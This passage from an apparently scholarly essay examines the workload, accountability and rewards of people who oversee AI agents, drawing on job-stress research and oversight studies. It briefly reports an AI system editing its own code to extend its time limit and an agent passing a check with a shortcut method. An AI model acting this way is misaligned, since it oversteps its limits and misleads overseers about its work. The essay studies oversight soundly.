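Refusals make her slower still. If a quarter of the requests she checks come back corrected for a second check, each request takes 12.5 minutes on average, and she can finish about 38 in a day. A manager who counts completed requests would then see the overseer who refuses most as the least productive. A naviHealth case manager told Ross and Herman about a similar time pressure. The case manager had 27 patients on the list, and 40 in one recent week, and said that doing everything the job required for each of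 them was "impossible".

Aghion and Tirole offer a reason why a sensible organisation might overload its superiors. A subordinate who expects his boss to be too busy to overrule him has more reason to look for good projects, because the ones he prefers are likely to go through. The firm loses some control but gains initiative, and in one version of the model the best arrangement always involves overload. This defence probably does not extend to AI agents. A coding agent does not work harder because its overseer is busy, so an employer who overloads her mainly gains a lower wage bill.

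Adding agents has its own arithmetic. Researchers who study the control of robots estimate how many machines one person can handle with a formula called fan-out:

agents per person = (unattended time ÷ attention time) + 1

Unattended time is how long an agent can run before it needs the overseer, and attention time is how long the overseer then spends on it. If each agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs ten minutes of review, one overseer can handle three agents, because there is time to review the other two while the first works.

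The formula suggests that one person can oversee more agents when each works independently for longer, but only if review time does not grow in proportion. If an agent runs for an hour and its work needs 30 minutes of review, the limit is still three agents. Faster agents lower the limit if review takes just as long. If the agent finishes the original 20 minutes' work in five and the review still takes ten, the limit falls to 1.5, so one person can no longer keep up with two agents. The developers in the interviews mostly delegated jobs that took an agent a minute or less. If each job needed five minutes of checking, the limit would be at most 1.2.

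Even these figures are upper limits. The formula assumes that agents need attention at regular intervals and never two at once, that the overseer loses no time switching between them, and that an agent does no harm while it waits. It also assumes that she knows when an agent needs her. A robot stuck against a wall is easy to notice, but a software agent that has gone wrong may carry on and report success. The formula estimates how many agents a person can keep busy, which may be more than she can oversee.

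### Information about what the agent did

Passi and Singh trace the information problem to what they call the goal-plan-execution gap. Something can go wrong when the agent turns a goal into a plan, and again when it turns the plan into action, often changing the plan along the way. The overseer sees only the goal and the output, and has to reconstruct the steps between them.

One example is The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Users could set a time limit for each experiment. In testing, when experiments ran over the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it instead of making the experiment faster. Someone who read only the results would have seen a finished experiment and no sign that the system had tried to change the limit.

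A subtler failure occurred in a computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork. Researchers there gave agents routine laboratory tasks to see whether they would use scientifically acceptable methods. In one task, an agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved with a light on and with it off. This meant calculating each fly's average speed in each condition, then averaging across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with figures within the permitted margin of error. When the team examined its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average.

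No amount of authority or time would have helped an overseer who had only the output file, because nothing in the file was wrong. She would have approved it, and approved the same procedure next time, when the chosen fly might not be typical.

The laboratory's lead researcher on the project, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, also had quick checks that worked. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so he plotted the two and looked for lines that rose and fell in turn. If they did not, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. He could read the plot in seconds and act on what it showed, but it could not reveal every error. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1. An agent that carelessly moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot would still look plausible.

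Giving the overseer a full log doesn't solve the problem, because the log can take too long to read. Passi and Singh describe a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to produce a two-word answer, the names of the two American cities farthest apart among those where presidents were born. Their log ran to 7,230 words. Reading it once at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, three times as long as the check in the example above. The overseer also can't safely rely on the agent's own explanation, which may be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Passi and Singh recommend that builders show the few signs that would reveal a failure in time to act on it.

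Their evidence comes largely from one laboratory, and they did not measure how many errors anyone caught. The setting probably makes oversight look more effective than it would be elsewhere, because the team's whole purpose was to examine agents, they knew the science, and they could take as long as they liked after each run. Even so, they missed the case of the single fly on their first look.

### The drone experiment

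The studies so far describe what overseers lack, but one experiment varied how much choice they had. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) reports its results on motivation and performance, and *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports those on responsibility.

The researchers recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274. Each watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone, along with readings such as altitude, battery level and wind speed. Towards the end of each video, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as a failed camera or an obstacle ahead. Ten seconds later the video disappeared and six possible actions appeared, including flying higher and landing at once. Participants had seven seconds to choose one. They then explained their choice and learned whether they had saved the drone.

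A simulated AI system supported participants by greying out actions it did not recommend, which they could no longer select. Each participant had six, four, two or one selectable actions throughout, a number assigned at random. In each of the first nine rounds, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never removed it. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one failure.

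People with a single option felt less autonomous than the other groups, and the gap grew with practice. It was small after the first drone, but after the fifth, the one-option group averaged about 4.1 on a seven-point scale of autonomy, while the other groups averaged between 4.8 and 5.1. The one-option group also came to find the task less meaningful, averaging about 4.7 after the ninth drone compared with 5.2 to 5.4 for the others. The number of options made no clear difference to how much people enjoyed the task, but the session lasted only about 40 minutes, so the experiment cannot show whether enjoyment would have fallen over weeks in such a job.

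The one-option group also decided faster, saved more drones and found the task less taxing than people with four or six options did. However, their accuracy can't be used to judge their oversight, because the only button they could press was always the right one. A participant who pressed it without looking would have saved all nine drones. Had the AI been right in 80% of cases, this group could have saved at most 80% of the drones. In the remaining cases, they could at best have refused the AI's action, with no way to offer a better one. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage depends on an accurate system.

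Among people who had some choice, those who felt more autonomous performed better. Their share of correct decisions was about five percentage points higher for each extra point on the autonomy scale. This may not show that latitude improves oversight, because participants rated their autonomy after they had learned whether the drone survived. Someone who had just saved it may well have agreed more readily that she could prevent crashes independently. The researchers did control the number of options, but those results give less support to the idea that latitude helps. Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options. A more detailed analysis found that people with six did about 15 percentage points worse than people with two in the first round, and that the gap had almost closed by the ninth.

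After the final crash, people with only one option, and therefore no choice, felt less morally responsible than those with two, four or six. The latter three groups did not differ significantly. The one-option group also felt that they had known less and contributed less to the crash, but they did not hold the AI's developer more responsible than the other groups did.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. This is plausible under the conditions they tested, which were a few minutes with a simulated drone and an AI that made no mistakes. The participants were not experienced pilots, nobody could get hurt, and every video contained an emergency, whereas a real overseer may wait weeks for one.

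### What makes a choice real

Everyone in the one-option group could still refuse by selecting nothing. Refusing could not save the drone, and participants rarely did it. The paper reports 50 refusals in its results and 44 in its discussion, out of about 2,800 decisions. Sterz and colleagues would call such a refusal a pseudo-option, which only seems to let a person influence the outcome. Their other examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace that routinely ignores the overseer's decisions. They distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as stopping an entire production line for no good reason.

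Their distinction is sound, but it is hard to apply to the naviHealth case managers. A person can be partly to blame for an outcome and still have had far too little control over it, and these managers may have been in that position. A manager could ask for more days, and the request occasionally succeeded, but each success counted against her target. She had some causal power, and therefore perhaps some moral responsibility for the patients she did not speak up for, but she had little latitude by the standard of job stress because using her influence put her livelihood at risk.

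A choice gives an overseer real latitude if a different decision would lead to a different result, she can find out in time which decision is better, and she can keep making that choice regularly. A veto that expires after 30 seconds doesn't give her real latitude if she needs ten minutes to understand the request. Neither does an unlimited right to refuse if each refusal puts her further behind. In the fruit-fly task, an overseer who sees only the output also lacks real latitude.

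Neither the number of buttons on the screen nor the overseer's own feeling of responsibility is a good guide to how much latitude an overseer has. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could use pseudo-choices to keep people feeling responsible. Their experiment comes close to demonstrating this, although they do not describe it that way. They asked participants about responsibility after the tenth round, in which every action failed. Participants with two or more options felt more responsible for the unavoidable crash than those with one.

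## Accountability: when answering for results improves attention and when it adds to the load

Step 3 of the argument is that accountability without latitude adds to an overseer's load. But many employers assume that people will check more carefully before approving something if their name goes on the approval. Both can be right. Experiments show that people sometimes check automation more carefully when they expect to have to explain themselves, and surveys link that expectation to tension and exhaustion. Much depends on what people have to answer for and whether they could have done anything about it.

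### Accountable, responsible, liable and blamed

Suppose a hotel chain uses an AI agent to manage reservations, and the agent cancels 60 valid bookings overnight. A night clerk was assigned to watch the agent, so she was responsible for that task. The operations director is accountable because he has to explain the cancellations to the board, which sets his bonus. The company is liable because its contracts oblige it to compensate the guests. The guests blame a programmer named in a newspaper, although he left the company before it bought the agent.

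The four often fall on one person. If the clerk must also explain herself to the director, who can dismiss her, she is accountable as well as responsible. He may also blame her, whether or not she deserves it.

Psychologists treat accountability as a state of mind. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015), a review of research on accountability at work, points out that the evaluation a person expects need never take place. An overseer who wrongly believes her manager reads the approval log feels accountable, while one who doesn't know his name goes on the incident report does not. By this standard, the Linux developer's signature makes him accountable only if he expects someone to ask him about it later.

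### When expecting to explain makes people think harder

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments on how accountability affects judgement. They concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also care about accuracy, be reasonably well informed, be interested in how the person reached the judgement, and have a legitimate reason for asking.

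These conditions make sense if people prefer to spend as little mental effort as possible. Someone who knows what the boss wants to hear can say it. Someone who has already committed to a decision can look for arguments in its favour, which psychologists call defensive bolstering. Someone who can do neither has to imagine the objections a critic might raise, and may find a real mistake in the process.

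Lerner and Tetlock's conditions are hard to meet, and Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Overseers often work under the wrong forms. Their manager may have made it plain that he wants the queue empty by Friday. A developer who planned the work with the agent is committed to it before the review begins. And if nobody asks about an approval until something breaks, asking is too late to improve the decision and mostly produces excuses. An employer could come closer to the conditions by having a knowledgeable colleague pick a few decisions each week and ask the overseer to explain them. The overseer would need to know about these conversations in advance, without knowing whether the colleague thinks she refuses too much or too little.

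Even ideal accountability mainly adds effort. Lerner and Tetlock found that it reduces mistakes caused by inattention but does little for people who lack the training to do better. It can also make judgement worse, because people trying hard to be thorough may give weight to irrelevant information. Hall and colleagues describe a study in which Tan, Ng and Mak gave auditors tasks of varying complexity. As the tasks became harder, performance declined among highly accountable auditors with little knowledge and among knowledgeable auditors with little accountability. The developer who shipped a feature in Go, a language he barely knew, resembles the first group. If he had expected to be interviewed about the code, he might only have read it twice.

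### Errors with automated aids

The most direct evidence on accountability and automation comes from flight simulators. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended what to do. In six of 100 events the aid stayed silent, and in six others it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students knew the aid could be wrong and the instruments were always right.

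Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while those without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, and only one of them followed none. Researchers call this tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of checking for oneself "automation bias". The aid was still useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others.

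In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in a similar task. They told four groups of students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards: one group its overall performance, another the accuracy of its decisions, another its speed, and another its tracking with the joystick. A comparison group did not have to justify anything. Automation bias was lower among students who had to justify their overall performance or accuracy. Having to justify speed or tracking did not reduce it.

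This is encouraging for overseers, with two qualifications. First, an employer who mainly asks how quickly requests are moving puts the overseer in something like the speed group. Second, the students had plenty of latitude by the standard of the previous section. Their instruments would have exposed every error, the right button worked, and in the NASA version a gauge stayed in its danger zone for ten seconds before resetting. The experiment therefore shows that accountability can help people use latitude they already have, but it didn't test whether accountability can make up for a lack of latitude.

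Results with professionals were weaker. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that imposed accountability made no significant difference to performance, perhaps because airline pilots already have so much accountability that an experimenter can add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.

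Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in work with automation, the one from 2000 and another by Shah and Bliss from 2017. Accountable participants did better in both, but both studies were about monitoring automation (supervisory control). Automation can also advise a person who then decides, or work interactively with a person towards a shared result, and accountability may have different effects in each arrangement. Wilkins tested the interactive arrangement with 40 people, who played a game in which they could share resources with an automated agent. Half expected an interview afterwards. The two groups differed in how much they shared and in the separate scores of player and agent, but not significantly in their combined scores or in any of six workload ratings. Sharing probably affects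 both separate scores, so all three differences may reflect the difference in sharing. The lack of a significant difference in workload is mildly reassuring, but a short game with 40 players cannot show much about the load of a permanent job.

There is little evidence so far on accountability in the oversight of modern AI, and the case for it still relies heavily on simulator experiments with students from about 25 years ago. In one experiment with an AI-based decision-support system, people who learned about the system's possible errors checked its output more intensively, but people who were reminded of their own responsibility did not. This result need not contradict the flight experiments, because a reminder is much weaker than an interview in which someone will ask about the person's performance. The drone study measured how responsible people felt but did not vary whom they had to answer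 to. *Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence* (Jauhiainen, 2025), a bachelor's thesis on the European Union's AI Act, concludes that accountability makes AI oversight more effective, but it relies on the older literature.

### Answering for the process or for the result

An overseer can be held accountable for how she makes a decision or for its outcome. If she examines a payment properly and approves it, but it turns out to be fraudulent, she has met a process standard and failed an outcome standard. The reverse is true if she approves a harmless payment without reading it.

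Process accountability looks better than outcome accountability in several of the experiments that Hall and colleagues review. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found in 1996 that people who answered for outcomes made poorer decisions and felt more stress over them. Brtek and Motowidlo found that process accountability led to more valid judgements, entirely because people were more attentive. But the advantage depends on the task. Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga found that process accountability helped when people could add up separate pieces of information, whereas outcome accountability helped when the meaning of one piece depended on the others. Reviewing an agent's work is often the second kind of task. For example, whether deleting a folder is routine or disastrous may depend on whether it was backed up first.

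The strongest result for outcome accountability comes from a ten-month geopolitical forecasting tournament. Researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. Those who answered for accuracy predicted better than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability, however, encouraged forecasters to share knowledge that others could use.

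Forecasters, however, make many predictions and eventually learn whether each was right. A single deleted database is much weaker evidence of an overseer's judgement, since a careful overseer can miss a rare error and a careless one can go years without encountering one. Process accountability therefore suits an overseer better, but it also has a weakness. If the process requires her to open every change and tick a box, she can comply without examining the changes in a way that might have led her to refuse one. It would be better to ask her afterwards what would have made her refuse.

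*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) discusses similar choices for intelligence agencies, where managers may answer for failing to check errors and analysts for making them. This division is harder to keep when an AI agent makes the mistake. Nobody can discipline the agent as they would an analyst, so the overseer may be held responsible for its errors as well as for failing to catch them.

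### Accountability as a source of strain

Accountability itself also seems to be stressful. In the studies Hall and colleagues review, people who feel more accountable generally report more tension at work, and some studies also find more emotional exhaustion and depressed mood. The results for job satisfaction are mixed. Accountability may engage people up to a point and then wear them out, in which case fitting a straight line to the data would hide both effects.

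*Dancing in Shackles*, a study of felt accountability and wellbeing, offers one explanation: accountability creates work overload. People who expect reward or punishment feel they must meet a higher standard and may work extra hours to meet it. They also feel less autonomous because the evaluation controls what they do. The load increases further when several people expect different things from them. For example, an overseer who answers to a manager for speed and to a security team for caution has to satisfy both in the same eight-hour shift.

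Step 3 depends on the more specific claim that accountability does the most harm to people with little latitude. This is an interaction claim, like the buffering hypothesis in Karasek's model, but with felt accountability in place of demands.

In 2006, Angela Hall and five co-authors published two studies that tested this interaction, using autonomy as the measure of control. The first examined job tension and job satisfaction, and the second examined job satisfaction and emotional exhaustion. Felt accountability was associated with worse results on these measures, but autonomy neutralised the relationship.

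This interaction is much clearer than those found in the literature on demands and control. One possible reason is that autonomy closely matches accountability, since being free to make a decision helps someone who expects to justify it. But the finding rests on only two studies, compared with dozens that found little or no buffering of demands, and the two relied on self-reports, which exhaustion can bias. Autonomy is also narrower than an overseer's latitude, because a developer may be free to decide how she reviews an agent's code and still lack the time to do it.

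Overseeing an AI agent is perhaps closer to answering for someone else's conduct than for one's own. Zellars, Hochwarter and colleagues (2011), in *Accountability for others, perceived resources, and well being*, surveyed two samples, of 201 and 182 people. Among those who felt they had few resources, tension rose and satisfaction fell steadily as they answered for more of what others did. Among those who felt they had plenty, the relationship was curved, and Hall and colleagues describe it as U-shaped for tension. Some accountability for others went with less tension than either very little or a great deal. If the pattern carries over to AI agents, which is an inference, an overseer with enough time and help might do well with a few agents and badly with a dozen.

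The effect of accountability also varies from person to person. Laird, Perryman and colleagues found that people with a strong personal reputation suffered less tension and depressed mood as their accountability increased, perhaps because one mistake threatens them less. *Workplace accountabilities* (2020), which tested its hypotheses in two samples collected four years apart, reports that people's self-regard, general negativity and habits of explaining events influence whether they see accountability as a worthy challenge or a threat. A new overseer with no track record may therefore find the same duty more stressful than a respected colleague would. None of these studies examined people who oversee AI, and the question is unsettled even for ordinary jobs. In December 2025, *Accountability at Work*, a study of Dutch healthcare staff, still described it as unclear whether accountability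 affects frontline professionals positively or negatively.

### How people protect themselves

People who expect to answer for something they cannot fully control may focus on making their actions easy to defend. *Working around* reports interviews with 31 physicians from eight hospitals. Complaints procedures, disciplinary committees and courts exist partly to uphold professional standards, but the physicians responded to them by reshaping their work in self-serving ways. Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999), an experiment at advertising agencies, shows how much the audience matters. When held accountable, research and account staff gave more weight to research in their predictions, while creative staff gave it less. Both groups seem to have moved towards what their own colleagues would accept, regardless of the evidence.

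A little arithmetic shows what an overseer might do in the same spirit. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, B the blame she expects if she approves a harmful action, and R the blame she expects if she refuses a harmless one. Refusing is safer for her when:

p·B > (1 − p)·R, or p > R ÷ (B + R)

If B is 100 and R is 5, the overseer protects herself by refusing anything with more than a 4.8% chance of harm. If nobody minds needless refusals, R is zero and she should refuse whenever there is any risk. Such excessive refusal makes the agent of little use.

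Now suppose her employer is more forgiving when she can show that the AI recommended the action, so that B falls to 50. Her threshold nearly doubles, to 9.1%. She now lets through actions she would have stopped before, although they are just as dangerous. Her attention and skill haven't changed, only the blame she expects. The naviHealth case managers faced a stronger version of this pressure, because their target rewarded them for staying close to the algorithm's prediction.

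Software can make it even more comfortable to follow the machine. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warns that decision-support interfaces can weaken users' sense of responsibility, particularly when users come to see the system as an authority. However, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, cite research in which people punish algorithms more than humans for errors. They reason that people examine advice more critically when accountability is high, and so notice an algorithm's known imperfections more. Accountability could therefore make an overseer rely on an agent more or less, depending partly on which mistakes the people she answers to would forgive.

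Over-documentation is less dramatic, but it takes time away from checking. In the earlier example, an overseer with 120 requests a day and ten minutes for each real check could examine 48 of them. If she adds a two-minute note to every check in case someone asks about it later, she can examine only 40, and her coverage falls from 40% to 33%. Some notes are worth the time because they help the next reviewer or reveal a recurring fault, but a note written only to prove that she looked protects only her.

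She may also spread herself too thin. In a 1978 experiment, Adelberg and Batson studied people who distributed financial aid and found that accountability made them less effective when there was too little money for everyone. They tended to give amounts too small to meet the need. An overseer who glances at all 120 requests so that none can be called neglected would be making much the same mistake. Other overseers put off the decision or hand it to someone else. Hall and colleagues cite evidence that accountability also increases decision avoidance.

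### Should accountability go further than control?

Management accountants have long debated how far people should answer for things outside their control. The controllability principle holds that an employer should judge people only on what they can influence. The reason is partly fairness and partly that punishing people for what they cannot avoid gives them little incentive to try.

Suppose an overseer can check a random 40% of requests and never misses a harmful one that she checks. If one harmful request arrives in a month, she has a 40% chance of avoiding an incident, while a colleague who approves everything has no chance. If five arrive, her chance of avoiding any incident falls to about 1% (0.4⁵). An employer who punishes overseers for any month with an incident will then punish her almost as often as her colleague, so she gains almost nothing by working hard.

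The principle can be too strict, though. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that a measure of performance is worth using whenever it adds information about a person's effort, even if luck also affects it. In the five-request month, the careful overseer lets through three harmful requests on average and the idle one lets through all five, a difference that would become visible over a year. An employer could reasonably look at the count, provided he compares it with what a careful person could achieve and does not treat every incident as proof of neglect.

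Robert Simons of Harvard Business School argued in 2005 that companies may deliberately make managers accountable for more than they control, because the gap forces them to be enterprising. A product manager who answers for customer satisfaction but does not run the factory has to persuade the people who do. Simons did not recommend such a gap for every job. He thought that a person's resources and the help colleagues will give must together match the demands of the job, which include the results the person answers for and the influence over others needed to achieve them.

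An overseer could sometimes meet these conditions. The Linux developer answers for code he did not write, but he can discard it, rewrite it or take another week before submitting it. Wide accountability may well make him more resourceful. A developer whose coding agents run under another team's settings is in a weaker position. If that team has to respond when she reports a dangerous permission, her accountability gives her a reason to pursue the matter, and she has a fair chance of getting it fixed. If the team can ignore her, she is still accountable but lacks the help that Simons considered necessary. Speed is another obstacle, since persuading a colleague takes days and an agent may act within seconds.

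Employees also direct their initiative toward whatever their employer measures. The naviHealth managers were held accountable for lengths of stay that they only partly controlled, because those depended heavily on how sick their patients were. They could find ways to get patients home safely sooner, but the target gave them just as much reason to stop asking for extra days.

Step 3 therefore needs a condition. Accountability can sharpen attention when an overseer knows in advance that she will have to explain her judgement, and has the authority, time and information to make a good one. It is more likely to add to her load when she answers for results she could not have changed. The two studies from 2006 are the best support for this second point, but they measured how people felt, while the flight experiments measured errors and gave everyone the means to avoid them. No experiment has yet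 varied both accountability and latitude among people overseeing AI agents and counted what they missed.

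## The effort-reward model: unseen successes and visible failures

An overseer can have all the authority, time and information she needs to stop an AI agent and still gain nothing by stopping it. Karasek's model does not account for this problem because it describes the task but not what the worker gets in return. The effort-reward imbalance model, which the German sociologist Johannes Siegrist published in 1996, starts with those rewards.

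The idea for the effort-reward model came from interviews with young and middle-aged men who had survived a first heart attack. Siegrist (2026), in *Effort–reward imbalance at work and health*, recalls that many had invested heavily in their jobs and then lost or nearly lost their position. His team compared 380 heart patients with a similar number of healthy people of the same age and sex. The patients had been through more such events, such as a boss breaking a promise of promotion or moving a skilled worker to an unskilled job. In a later study that followed blue-collar workers, high effort combined with low status-related reward was five times as common among those who developed heart disease as among the rest.

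### Effort, reward and overcommitment

People generally expect a fair return for doing something useful for others, and the model treats employment as such an exchange. Workers put in effort, and employers reward them with pay, esteem and status (promotion prospects and job security). The model predicts harm when effort stays high and reward stays low. Uniklinik Düsseldorf's *The ERI Model*, an account from the institute that Siegrist used to direct, reports that high reward for little effort does not seem to affect health.

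Workers may put up with a bad exchange because they have no other job available, or because they hope that extra effort now will bring promotion later. They may also be overcommitted, Siegrist's term for a personal pattern of striving excessively at work. Overcommitted people start thinking about work problems as soon as they get up, and lie awake if they have put off something they meant to do that day. The pattern may come from a person's own motivation or from the job, as with piecework. The model predicts that overcommitment harms health directly and also makes an imbalance between effort and reward more harmful.

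### Responsibility in the questionnaires

*Psychometric properties of the Effort-Reward Imbalance Questionnaire* (Siegrist, Li and Montano, 2014) describes a long and a short version of the questionnaire, in which workers rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 4. The long version counts responsibility as effort, since one of its six effort statements is "I have a lot of responsibility in my job". The short version omits that statement and keeps only the effort statements about time pressure, interruptions and a job that has become more demanding over the past few years.

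If an employer makes a developer answerable for an agent's work and changes nothing else, her effort score could rise on the long version and stay the same on the short one, unless she also felt that her job had become more demanding. The long version has the ambiguity that led Karasek to avoid the word "responsibility", since a developer who can reject the agent's work and one who cannot may both agree that they have a lot of it. Neither version includes a question about whether people expect blame for mistakes they could not have prevented.

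### Calculating the ratio

Researchers usually express the imbalance as a ratio:

ER = E ÷ (R × c)

E is the total effort score and R is the total reward score. The correction factor c is the number of effort statements divided by the number of reward statements. The short version has three effort statements (scores from 3 to 12) and seven reward statements (scores from 7 to 28), so c is 3/7, as in the scoring example from Stockholm University (2019).

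Take two overseers who both score 11 for effort. One scores 14 for reward and the other 24:

- 11 ÷ (14 × 3/7) = 11 ÷ 6 = 1.83
- 11 ÷ (24 × 3/7) = 11 ÷ 10.29 = 1.07

The ratio is the average effort answer divided by the average reward answer. The first overseer averages 3.67 on effort and 2 on reward, so her ratio is 1.83. This does not mean that she works 83% harder than her pay deserves, or that her risk of illness is 83% higher. Siegrist and colleagues say that nobody has clinically validated a ratio of 1 as a threshold. They recommend using the ratio as a continuous scale or comparing, for example, the highest quarter of workers with the rest. The second overseer's ratio is slightly above 1 although she feels well rewarded, because her effort score is close to the maximum.

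The ratio also doesn't show how much effort people put in or how much reward they get. Someone who scores 6 for effort and 14 for reward has a ratio of exactly 1, and so does someone with the maximum scores of 12 and 28. Pay has a limited influence on the ratio because only one of the seven reward statements is about it, while the other six concern respect, prospects and security. If the first overseer went from strongly disagreeing to strongly agreeing that her salary was adequate, her reward score would rise from 14 to 17 and her ratio would fall only to 1.51.

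### Heart disease

The largest single test of the model, *Effort–Reward Imbalance at Work and Incident Coronary Heart Disease* (Dragano, Siegrist and colleagues, 2017), pooled individual records from 11 European cohort studies. It followed 90,164 employees without known heart disease for an average of 9.8 years, during which 1,078 had a heart attack or died of coronary disease. The risk was 16% higher among employees who reported an imbalance between effort and reward (95% confidence interval 1% to 34%). It was still 16% higher after adjustment for social position, lifestyle and job strain, but the lower end of the confidence interval fell to zero. About 15 in every 10,000 employees developed the disease each year, so the increase amounts to roughly two extra cases per 10,000 employees a year.

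The separate results for effort and reward do not fit the theory well. Employees with high effort had about the same risk of heart disease as those with low effort (a hazard ratio of 0.99), while those with low reward had an 18% higher risk. Under the model, high effort and low reward together do more harm than either alone, but here low reward alone predicted heart disease about as well as the full effort-reward ratio.

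Employees with both an effort-reward imbalance and job strain had a 41% higher risk than those with neither, while those with only one had a 16% higher risk. The effects seem to add together, which suggests the two models describe partly separate problems.

Siegrist reports a larger increase in heart disease risk, about 50% across nine longitudinal studies, with estimates ranging from 16% to 142%. The pooled figure of 16% is probably more reliable, because results on this question had already been published for only one of its 11 cohorts, so selective publication had less chance to inflate it. Research on job strain and depression showed a similar gap between published and unpublished results.

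### Depression

The figures for depression are larger but harder to trust. Siegrist and Wege describe a review of eight cohort studies with 84,963 people, in which workers with an imbalance had 1.49 times the odds of later developing a depressive disorder. In Siegrist's 2026 review, which draws on 20 reports, the risk was about 65% higher.

A Danish committee that decides which illnesses qualify for compensation as occupational diseases commissioned a review, *Are depressive disorders caused by psychosocial stressors at work?* (Mikkelsen, Coggon and colleagues, 2021), which was more sceptical. The reviewers arrived at a similar number, 1.53, but doubted it because the results varied widely, every study relied on workers' own descriptions of their jobs, few adjusted for many other causes of depression, and there were signs of publication bias. Questionnaires and prescription records also classify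 many people as depressed who would not meet the criteria in a clinical interview. The reviewers calculated that this error could produce a relative risk of up to 1.5 even if work had no effect on true depressive episodes.

Shoman, Ranjbar and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal association of exposure to work-related stress with major depressive disorder*, avoided that problem by using clinical interviews. They followed 959 people in Lausanne, Switzerland, for an average of 3.6 years. A rise of one standard deviation in the effort-reward ratio was associated with 1.22 times the odds of a depressive episode, though the confidence interval (1.003 to 1.49) barely excluded no effect. Among the 485 people who had never been depressed, the association was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for burnout. But only about 7% of this group became depressed, so the study could easily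 have missed a modest effect. Among people who had recovered from an earlier depression, the ratio did not predict another episode.

Evidence on overcommitment is thinner. *Effort-Reward Imbalance, Over-Commitment and Depressive Episodes at Work*, a survey of 10,034 Brazilian public-sector workers, found depressive episodes 3.62 times as common among the most overcommitted quarter. But the survey measured everything at the same time, and depression can itself keep people awake worrying about work. In the Lausanne study, which measured overcommitment first, overcommitment did not significantly predict later depressive episodes. Siegrist acknowledges that most studies leave overcommitment out.

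He also acknowledges that few intervention studies have tested whether correcting an imbalance improves health, and that the sound ones found benefits only for burnout and high blood pressure. He adds that the model focuses on the workplace and does not adequately capture wider changes, including artificial intelligence. For example, a manager may value an overseer's work but be unable to promise that the overseer's job will exist in two years.

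### What an overseer gets for a good catch

No study appears to have measured effort-reward imbalance among people who oversee AI, so applying the model to them is an inference. The inference starts from what a manager can see after each decision.

| Overseer's decision | If the action was harmful | If the action was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | A delay, and no damage | A delay, and no damage |
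| Approves | Work finished on time, then perhaps an incident with her name on it | Work finished on time |

To a manager, a refusal that prevents harm looks the same as one that blocks a harmless action, so an overseer's best work can look like obstruction. If she stops an agent from deleting a customer database, the customers keep their data, as they would have if she had refused something harmless. She can explain what she prevented, but she cannot show the damage. An approval that goes wrong is much easier to trace, because the log records who gave it.

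This asymmetry is weaker in some jobs. When a reviewer finds a bug in an agent's code, her comment and the corrected version show colleagues that she found something, though not the harm it would have caused. A developer who checks his own agent's work also gets credit for the finished product. The asymmetry is likely to be greatest when oversight is the whole job and somebody else gets the credit for what the agent produces.

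An overseer who reviews carefully can also lose the respect of her colleagues. Suppose she approves the work of five developers' agents, and the developers' bonuses depend on how many features they release. Every hour she spends on a doubtful change delays one of them. Her manager may praise caution in general and still ask why the release is late. Promotions may go to the people who released the most, even though some of their work was safe only because she corrected it.

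Esteem also depends on knowing that the work had some effect, and the university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant were unsure whether their corrections mattered. Job security may be poor too. A clerk who used to handle refunds and now watches an agent handle them has good reason to agree with the questionnaire's statement about expecting an undesirable change at work. If approving refunds takes less skill than handling them did, she is in a similar position to the skilled workers in Siegrist's early research whose employers moved them to unskilled jobs.

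### Full authority, little reward

Poor reward is a different problem from lack of control. Imagine a senior engineer who can block any release, take as long as she likes and read every record of what the agents did. Over three years she stops four changes that would have caused serious outages, but each annual appraisal mentions only the delays she caused. Karasek's model would class her job as active and predict average strain and plenty of learning. Siegrist's model predicts stress because she puts in a lot of effort for little reward, and giving her more authority would not help with that.

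Conversely, an overseer's rewards may balance her effort even though she has almost no latitude. A bank might pay her well, promote her and praise her diligence while its agents complete payments before she can read them.

In extreme cases the two problems merge, as they did for the naviHealth case managers who feared losing their jobs. An overseer whose manager doesn't thank her still has her authority, although over the years she may use it less often.

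### Do badly rewarded people do less?

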